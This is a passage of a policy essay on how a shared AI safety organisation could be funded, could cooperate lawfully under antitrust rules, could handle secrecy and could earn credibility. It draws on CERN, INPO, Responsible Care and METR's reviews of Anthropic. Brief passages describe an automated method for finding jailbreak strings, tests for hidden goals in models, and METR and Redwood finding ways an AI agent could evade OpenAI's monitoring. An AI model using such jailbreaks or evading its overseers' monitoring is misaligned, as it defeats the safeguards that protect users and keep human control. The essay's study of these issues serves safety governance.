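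Credits are useful to a laboratory that wants to run AI models, but it can't pay salaries with them or spend them with the donor's competitors. They also probably cost the donor less than their stated value, because a company prices its models above the cost of running them. For the Biosecurity Lab this may be a good bargain, since it mainly needs the models as tools. A safety organisation, however, would investigate the donor's own models. If it ran its tests on the donor's computers, the donor might be able to see which tests it used, and could refuse more credits after an embarrassing result. The organisation should therefore have enough cash to rent computing power from someone else.

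### Pledges that depend on other pledges

If contributions are voluntary, each developer has a reason to free ride on the others. In the earlier example, a test for deception cost $30 million and was worth $20 million to each of three developers, so none of them would pay for it alone.

Suppose each of the three developers promises $10 million on condition that the other two promise the same. If the other two sign, a developer pays $10 million for a test worth $20 million to it if it signs too, and gets nothing if it refuses. If either of the others refuses, it pays nothing even if it has signed. No developer can lose by signing, as long as the test is really worth $20 million to it.

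Requiring every developer to sign gives each one a veto. One might refuse to sign unless its bill falls to $5 million, and the other two would still come out ahead by paying $12.5 million each. Founders could instead let the agreement take effect if only two developers sign, each paying $15 million. But if the organisation then published the test, the third developer would get it for free, so each would hope to be the one left out.

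CERN's convention would take effect only when seven countries had ratified it, including Switzerland, the host, and the ratifying countries accounted for at least 75% of the planned contributions. With the 2026 shares, a 75% threshold could still be met if Germany alone stayed out, but not if any two of Germany, Britain and France did. The convention also discouraged waiting by requiring countries that joined later to contribute to equipment already bought, which reduced the earlier members' bills.

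The founders of an AI body could similarly agree to pay 1% of revenue once developers earning 75% of frontier AI revenue had signed. They would need an outsider to calculate the shares, since each company would know its own figures best. The agreement would resemble the assurance contract that Brundage suggested for pooling computing power, but money is easier to count than computing power or staff, because a company could meet those promises with old chips or with people it didn't want.

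With a conditional pledge, no member has to pay first, but members could still stop paying later. CERN takes away a country's vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the previous one. CERN's convention also prevented members from giving notice to leave during its first seven years. Seven years is a long commitment for an AI company, though even two or three would let researchers plan large experiments.

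### Why credit ratings went wrong

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors mostly paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the large agencies began to charge the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. On this account, the change dealt with free riding but created a conflict of interest.

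The conflict became especially serious when banks began selling securities backed by large bundles of mortgages. A few banks supplied much of the business, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could hire another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was one reason, and the agencies' poor models of house prices were another. But an agency that expected to lose clients if it gave lower ratings had little reason to look for faults in its models.

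The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. It fits the White House Accord well, because each signatory chooses and pays its own auditor. If an auditor delays one company's model, the other five may choose a different auditor. The analogy fits a compulsory levy less well. If one organisation collects the money and tests every model, a developer can't switch to another tester, and the organisation receives the same amount whether the model passes or fails.

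Who chooses the auditor may therefore matter as much as who pays. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced this with a study. An AI body could similarly pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to developers, perhaps at random among those with the right expertise. Developers would still pay into the fund, but none could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

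It should also avoid relying on penalties for income, because staff might then punish members to close a deficit, or overlook offences to keep a major contributor happy. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives the year's fines as $74.2 million, less than 5% of the regulator's operating revenue. FINRA budgets for no income from fines, accounts for them separately and spends them only on approved purposes.

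### Separate money for rules and tools

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes dividing the organisation, which would go further than a common fund because AI companies would pay for the shared testing tools but not for the safety specifications. Their money might go through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. If every evaluator used the same tools, their results would be easier to compare. For the evaluations, the article suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights.

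This division is practical because governments and foundations could afford to fund the specifications. A team of 50 people writing them would cost about $16 million a year at FINRA's average cost per employee. Tools and computing power would cost far more, but the companies have the money. The division also gives the strictest protection to the specifications, where a small change could help a company most. For instance, lowering the pass mark on a test for hidden goals could save a developer months of work.

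This arrangement would not remove the industry's influence completely. Companies that pay for testing tools can develop good ones for the dangers they want to measure and neglect the rest, and specification writers would struggle to require a test that no tool could run. The non-industry funders should therefore pay for a few tools as well, particularly ones that test for dangers that could delay a profitable model. Research on new safety methods does not fit neatly into either category. A general levy could support it if independent scientists, rather than the companies, chose the projects.

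### The conditions on public money

Using government money instead of company money would replace one conflict of interest with another. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a poorly designed testing body could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies. A military agency might want to keep a newly discovered attack method for its own use, and funding the research would put it in a good position to demand secrecy.

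Governments also have economic aims. HM Treasury announced the extra money for the AI Security Institute as part of a package that would support British industry and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. The institute can still do good work, but a government that wants its own AI companies to catch up may be less willing to pay for a safety method that delays them.

*Independent AGI Safety Companies* proposes government funding with a charter that protects the recipients from day-to-day politics, as central banks are protected. A charter would help protect appointments and research decisions, but it would do less to protect funding, because central banks earn their own income, whereas a safety organisation might have to ask politicians for a new budget every year.

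CERN's convention offers stronger protection because it bars military work and forbids staff to take instructions from any government. These rules are easier to keep when the subject has little immediate military use. Governments would probably not accept a complete ban on military involvement in a body that tests models for hacking or weapons skills, because they would want its warnings. They could instead agree that public money may fund finding and fixing dangers but not exploiting them, and that no government may cancel its contribution partway through a budget period because it dislikes a result.

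## Can rivals share safety work lawfully and securely?

Competing developers can probably do safety research together without breaking the law, but an agreement to delay their models could be challenged in court. The need for secrecy also limits what they can share. Some safety findings help people build stronger models or attack existing ones, and any organisation that could access every leading model would attract spies.

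### Why agreements between rivals are risky

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bars companies from agreeing to compete less with one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group.

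The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the loss. If a court found that an illegal pause had reduced the value of 20 million AI subscriptions by $5 a month for three months, the loss would be $300 million and the developers would owe $900 million.

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 and want to represent paying customers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object only to the alleged agreement between the rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

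### Testing, requiring and delaying

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines four legal concerns. Developers restrict output if they agree to build or release less. They fix prices if, for example, they agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that each can afford safety research. They divide markets if one agrees to serve businesses and the other consumers. They can also weaken competition without an explicit agreement by exchanging sensitive information, such as release dates.

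The table applies these concerns to three things a shared safety organisation might do.

| Concern | Publishing a joint test | Requiring a safety method | Agreeing to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | Very little | Models that fail stay off the market | The delay is itself a restriction |
| Fixed prices | None, if members set prices separately | Members might agree on how to pass on the cost | Less choice could keep prices up |
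| Divided markets | Only if members split research by type of customer | The rule could shut out developers that can't comply | Members might delay in different markets |
| Sensitive information | Testers may learn a rival's plans | Results show who is ready to release | Members have to discuss release dates |

Publishing a joint test is the safest of the three, because each developer can still ignore it. Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns by testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. The organisation could reduce the remaining risk by having its own staff examine unreleased models and tell members only how well the test worked.

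Requiring a method is riskier. If members had to run the hypothetical hidden-goals test before release, the rule would delay all their models by two months. It could also favour some developers over others, as happened with an American safety code for electrical wiring. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and a jury put its loss at $3.8 million, to be tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. An AI body would be less exposed to such a suit if independent experts chose its methods based on published evidence and developers outside the organisation could object.

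An agreed delay is the hardest to defend. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could condemn this per se as a restriction of output.
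- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still keeps another's product off the market.
- A law requires the pause. Complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

A pause that works needs commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. OpenAI's promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival and "start assisting" it raises a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and a court might call the result an agreement to restrict output.

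A safety motive may not protect rivals from antitrust liability. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the US Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Frontier AI could be different, because its worst risks fall on people who never bought the product, and courts sometimes avoid the per se rule for unfamiliar arrangements. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that before a judge had agreed.

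### What research laws protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research some protection in the United States. Courts must judge a research venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, and the members may recover their legal fees if they win. The act probably does not cover pauses. If it did, notification would save the developers $600 million in the example of the illegal pause.

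The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so developers could design the hidden-goals test together under it. It excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, which makes a joint rule against releasing untested models much harder to protect. The act also guarantees the rule of reason only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation between researchers might not qualify.

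Standards organisations get similar protection, but only if they write voluntary standards through an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. The act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning might therefore give its founders little protection, even if it qualified.

A 2023 European Union regulation exempts many joint research agreements, on the grounds that companies with complementary skills and assets can make faster progress together. Competitors qualify automatically only if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% when they sign. Every member must have access to the final results, and members lose the exemption if they agree to fix prices or, in most cases, limit output. The three leading American developers together would probably exceed 25%, so they would have to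 show that their agreement promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed only necessary restrictions and left enough competition.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could also consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on collaboration between competitors. They described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally presume a collaboration lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that leading AI developers would have met either condition, but the guidelines also explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason.

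The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) list the agencies' reasons, including outdated analysis, safe harbours with no basis in statute and a failure to deal with technologies such as AI. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

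Dario Amodei's request for a narrow waiver that September met a hostile response. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that this was his personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley also ruled out supporting an exemption. In October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but proposed a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

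When companies ask for permission to slow down together, suspicion is reasonable because they could use the delay to protect their profits, but this is a weaker argument against joint research. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

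The White House Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Mascellino reported, but a voluntary accord, even one signed by a president, does not exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act. In November, seven weeks after the signing, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case in doubting that agencies could lawfully trade competition for safety at all.

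### Which legal reform would help most?

Felstead proposes changes that Congress or the agencies could make, and considers a legal duty to pause the cleanest solution.

| Reform | Who would have to act | Would it cover a joint pause? | Would it protect against private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow temporary, reviewable safety pauses under the research act | Congress | Yes | Partly, since courts would weigh the benefits |
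| Exempt the exchange of information about frontier risks | Congress | No | Yes, for the exchange |
| Issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research | Justice Department and FTC | Possibly | No |
| Encourage companies to request a business review letter | Justice Department | If the department approved it | No |
| Require developers to stop at specified levels of danger | Congress | Yes | Largely |

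The exemption for information would copy a 2015 law that let companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI that would still let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Companies seeking a business review letter describe their plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that fear of the department declining to say has discouraged AI developers from asking.

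Guidance is the most popular option among the Chamber's experts, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. It would be most useful for joint research, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. Developers could start that research under the existing act, notify the agencies and request a letter. They should leave compulsory delays to a regulator or a body with clear statutory powers. The final version of Hassabis's proposal could become such a body.

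The president could also use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A safety pause might qualify, but only if the administration supported it.

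### Safety findings that help attackers

Sharing a finding can be lawful but unwise. Some safety methods, such as learning from human feedback, also improve rivals' products. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal which steps are hardest, which would be useful to a criminal.

In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues published an automated method for finding strings of characters that make chatbots answer harmful requests. They found the strings using open models, whose weights anyone can download, but many of the strings also worked on commercial products such as ChatGPT. They had warned the companies beforehand. A company could block the published strings fairly easily, but an attacker could use the method to generate more. The paper also gave other researchers an attack to test their defences against.

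The organisation could publish how the hidden-goals test works and how often it fails, but keep secret the scenarios used on new models. A developer might still learn enough to build a good imitation of the test and train its models on that.

### A target for spies

A shared body could leak secrets that its members had protected well. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop uranium centrifuges together through Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, where he translated secret German design documents. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 and used the designs to help the country build a bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An AI safety organisation would also have to guard against leaks from suppliers and translators as well as from its own scientists.

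Suppose three developers each have a 5% chance a year of having their best model's weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. The chance of all three models being stolen in the same year would be 0.0125%. If a shared laboratory kept copies of all three and had the same 5% chance of a breach, that chance would rise to about 5%, roughly 400 times as high. The expected number of stolen models would roughly double, from 0.15 a year to 0.30.

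The organisation could avoid most of this added risk by never holding copies. Its staff would work on each developer's premises, as OpenAI's embedded assessors do. They could still leak secrets from memory, so each developer should have its own team of testers. Separate teams would also reduce the antitrust risk from sensitive information. But they would find it harder to compare models, and the organisation would need more of the experts it already struggles to hire.

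### Tiered access and what it costs

Under tiered access, people see only what they need. An AI safety organisation might use four tiers.

| Tier | What it would contain | Who would have access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | How methods work, the evidence for them and each model's overall result | Anyone |
| Restricted | Jailbreaks that developers have not fixed and details of recent incidents | Safety and security staff at developers |
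| On site | Unreleased models and their weights | A small team at each developer |
| Classified | Weapons knowledge and new methods of attack | People with security clearance |

The main drawback is that fewer people can find mistakes. If each reader independently had a 2% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety test, ten cleared reviewers would have an 18% chance of finding it, while 200 outside readers would have a 98% chance. Clearance rules would also exclude many good researchers because of their nationality. Officials would have to assign each finding to a tier, and they would tend to choose too high a tier if their superiors would blame them for a leak but never for unnecessary secrecy.

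If only paying members can join the restricted tier, other developers would be left with known flaws in their models, and their users would be less safe. The excluded developers might also sue. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down rules that helped members of the Associated Press, a news agency, keep out competing newspapers. The safety organisation should give urgent warnings to any developer that can keep them confidential, whether or not it is a member.

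### What could the United States and China share?

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rival states could share work on verification and protocols more safely than work on infrastructure and evaluations. A common definition of a serious incident, or an agreed way to report one, would be an easy place to start.

Joint experiments on open models would be a good next step. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American researchers can already study them without an agreement. Scientists from both countries could develop the hidden-goals test on those models and publish it. Each country could then run the test on its own secret models. This would spread the method without exposing the secret models' weights, but neither country could be sure the other was reporting its results honestly.

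The two governments should probably not exchange unfixed jailbreaks or detailed tests of models' weapons skills, because either government could use them in an attack. They could still warn each other of dangers, for example that criminals have started using a model to hack hospitals.

Politics may prevent cooperation even on the safer topics. By October 2026 Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Even without an agreement between their governments, scientists can still publish work that both countries use.

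### Should publication be the default?

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy often leaves defenders ignorant for longer than attackers. In 1974 IBM's engineers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to break codes, while designing a cipher for the American government. They strengthened the cipher against it but kept the technique secret after talks with the National Security Agency. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL that the technique could break easily. Academic researchers rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990, after which other designers could defend against it.

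Publishing safety work also has legal advantages. Rivals that publish a safety method are harder to accuse of excluding other companies. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States, but it generally does not apply to published research. An international laboratory that published its work would therefore need fewer licences than one that shared it only among members.

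In Gan's model, labs slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, which is a reason to doubt that secrecy about capabilities makes a race safer. But the model covers only the risk of AI escaping control. It can't show that publishing a jailbreak or a weapons test would be safe, because criminals or hostile states could misuse them.

The main objection to openness is that nobody can take back a publication. An organisation that wrongly withholds a finding can still release it later, though people may be harmed in the meantime. Software security offers a practical compromise in which publication is delayed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. AI flaws can take longer to fix, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot repair copies others have downloaded.

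A shared organisation could publish by default and require anyone who wants to withhold a finding to explain what harm publishing it would cause. Secrecy would end after 90 days unless a panel independent of the developers renewed it. Most findings about how to train, monitor and test models would come out quickly. The panel could keep instructions for making a weapon secret indefinitely, but a company could not suppress an embarrassing result just by calling it dangerous.

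## What would make the organisation credible?

Rules about access and publication help only if people believe the organisation will follow them. Members need to believe their rivals will keep their commitments, or each will prepare for the others to cheat. Governments and the public need to believe the organisation restrains the industry rather than shielding it from regulation. Researchers need to believe its findings are sound, because developers will not accept a two-month delay for a test they distrust.

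A policy that reassures one group may worry another. For example, a company will tell inspectors more if they promise to keep the information confidential, but the public then has to take the inspectors' word for the result. The American nuclear and chemical industries both set up shared safety programmes after disasters, but they dealt with this problem very differently.

### How nuclear operators police one another

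In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. In December 1979 American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

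About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some work for INPO and others are engineers and managers on loan from other plants. They watch operators at work, interview staff and read maintenance records, then compare what they find with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the law. The plant then gets a rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the heads of all member companies at a private annual meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how embarrassing a poor rating could be in front of their peers. The executives had good reason to care about one another's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against them all.

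A poor rating also costs money. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only INPO members and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. American regulations require operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO would struggle to stay in business.

Even so, INPO could not always make a company change. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, its peer pressure was much more effective after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO repeatedly criticised the plant's management during the 1980s, without much success. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president told the owner that its management still had not changed enough, and the company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

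The industry's record did improve. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules and there were no plants outside INPO to compare with. INPO's inspections also missed problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught a large hole that acid had eaten in the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. When workers discovered it in 2002, only a lining about a centimetre thick was left.

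INPO is much less credible to the public than to its members. A campaign group sued the NRC for INPO reports on plant incidents, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. This secrecy is acceptable to the public because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes the results, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI.

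### What Responsible Care changed

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Four years later the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, partly to win back public trust. Every member had to commit to the programme's codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters.

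The codes were detailed, but the association had few ways to enforce them. Members assessed their own progress, and the public could not see how each company had done. In the programme's first decade, the association did not expel any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used data from 1987 to 1996 on more than 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American law required these plants to report their toxic chemical releases to the government, whether or not their owners had joined.

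King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. Large plants usually release more than small ones, so they also estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each industry and year. If plants of a certain size typically released 100 units, one that released 150 counted as dirty, even if a much larger plant released 500. They combined the plants' scores into a score for each company and tracked how the company scores changed.

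The companies that joined tended to be larger, to have better-known brands and to pollute more for their size. Emissions were falling across the industry, so members could truthfully say they were improving. But they improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

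Companies chose whether to join, so an unmeasured difference between members and non-members could explain part of the result. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) later used a method designed to deal with this problem and came to a similar conclusion. It estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

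The same two researchers reported a more encouraging result in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), where they estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. A voluntary AI body might similarly do well at preventing failures that embarrass the developer, such as a chatbot leaking customers' data, but do much less about dangers that fall mainly on others.

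### How far the two cases carry over to AI

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster and under threat of stricter regulation, but they differed mainly in how they held members to their standards. INPO inspected plants, told other executives what it found and could make a bad result expensive. It was also backed by a regulator that could shut a plant. Responsible Care in the 1990s relied mostly on members to report honestly and to feel ashamed if they fell behind.

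The inspections would carry over to AI fairly well, since outside evaluators already work inside frontier developers. The insurance would carry over only if governments made developers buy it, because a company that can legally operate without insurance can ignore its insurer's demands.

Peer pressure would be harder to copy. American nuclear companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so an engineer who learned how another company maintained its pumps could not use that knowledge to take its customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn a great deal about how to build a better model. Like the nuclear companies, developers fear a disaster that would discredit them all, but until one happens, each may gain from a rival's embarrassment.

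Offshore oil drilling is a closer parallel in this respect. After the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute similar to INPO. It recognised that oil companies compete more than nuclear operators and have more technology to protect. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute (API) could not credibly police safety while lobbying for the industry. In 2011 the industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API. An AI body should be separate from any group that lobbies for developers, including on safety laws.

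Nuclear inspectors also had a better idea of what they were looking for. By 1979, engineers had decades of reactor experience and broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like. There is no such agreement about a well-aligned model. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and is developing in ways that are difficult to predict. Hatz replies that it is useful to discover why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. INPO's confidential ratings, for example, depend on a strong regulator and a settled idea of good practice, and AI has neither.

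### Why should rivals trust a promise?

A company that has made sacrifices for safety is more believable than one that hasn't, but its rivals may still doubt that it will keep a particular promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over this between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's main safety policy had abandoned the company's commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, even if others did not. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had lost Anthropic money or political support, such as strict filters on biological questions and its backing for a Californian safety law.

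Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The measures are good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety. But a rival deciding whether to delay its own model needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and it can't rely on a policy that Anthropic can change by itself, however sincere Anthropic's leaders are.

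Penalties can make the organisation credible, and they work best alongside inspections, because inspectors with good access can deter cheating with a smaller penalty. Suppose a developer would gain $400 million by secretly skipping a required test, and inspectors would have a 60% chance of catching it. The developer would lose money on average only if the penalty were above about $667 million. If better access raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about $444 million would be enough.

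A penalty deters a developer only if it arrives in time to matter. A developer that expected to reach AGI within months might not care about a fine it would pay two years later. Members could deposit the money in advance in an account that the organisation controls, so that the organisation would not have to sue to collect.

### What METR could and could not establish

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models. In its 186-page report of August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The research organisation METR read an internal version of the report and published its conclusions that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

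METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because their training or safeguards were good. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

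A reader of the public report could not have learned that last point, so even this limited access was useful. But the reviewers relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their own work as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had omitted or missed something. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also says that a filter for chemical and biological requests had an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier. Outsiders who read only Anthropic's reports could not have found that gap before Anthropic did.

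Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, even when the company behaves well. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them damning, and the company blocks three of the four. Readers would see one damning review out of seven and think much better of the company than the evaluator did.

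METR had far better access in its next project at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and said that evaluators should have no shares in the company or financial dependence on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for just over eleven weeks. They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

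That is about 28 weeks of work for one person, compared with about 40 for an INPO team's visit to a single plant. METR still reached important conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

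The public could check less of this work than of the October review. METR was free to give its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and in a race it is a legitimate safety concern, but it also means that evaluators who look deeper may be able to share less of what they find.

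METR also wanted to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability research and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this planned check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. This would be a serious gap for a shared organisation, because its members might promise to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety, and their rivals would want proof.

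Some reviewers test a system by attacking it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways an AI agent could evade the company's monitoring, and they found several. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny. An exercise like this can prove that a safeguard has a flaw. Finding none is weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because a cleverer attacker or a stronger model might still get through.

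Outside criticism can also lead a company to correct itself. Earlier in 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of an updated review. One evaluator can also work with several rivals at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

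### Are the evaluators independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

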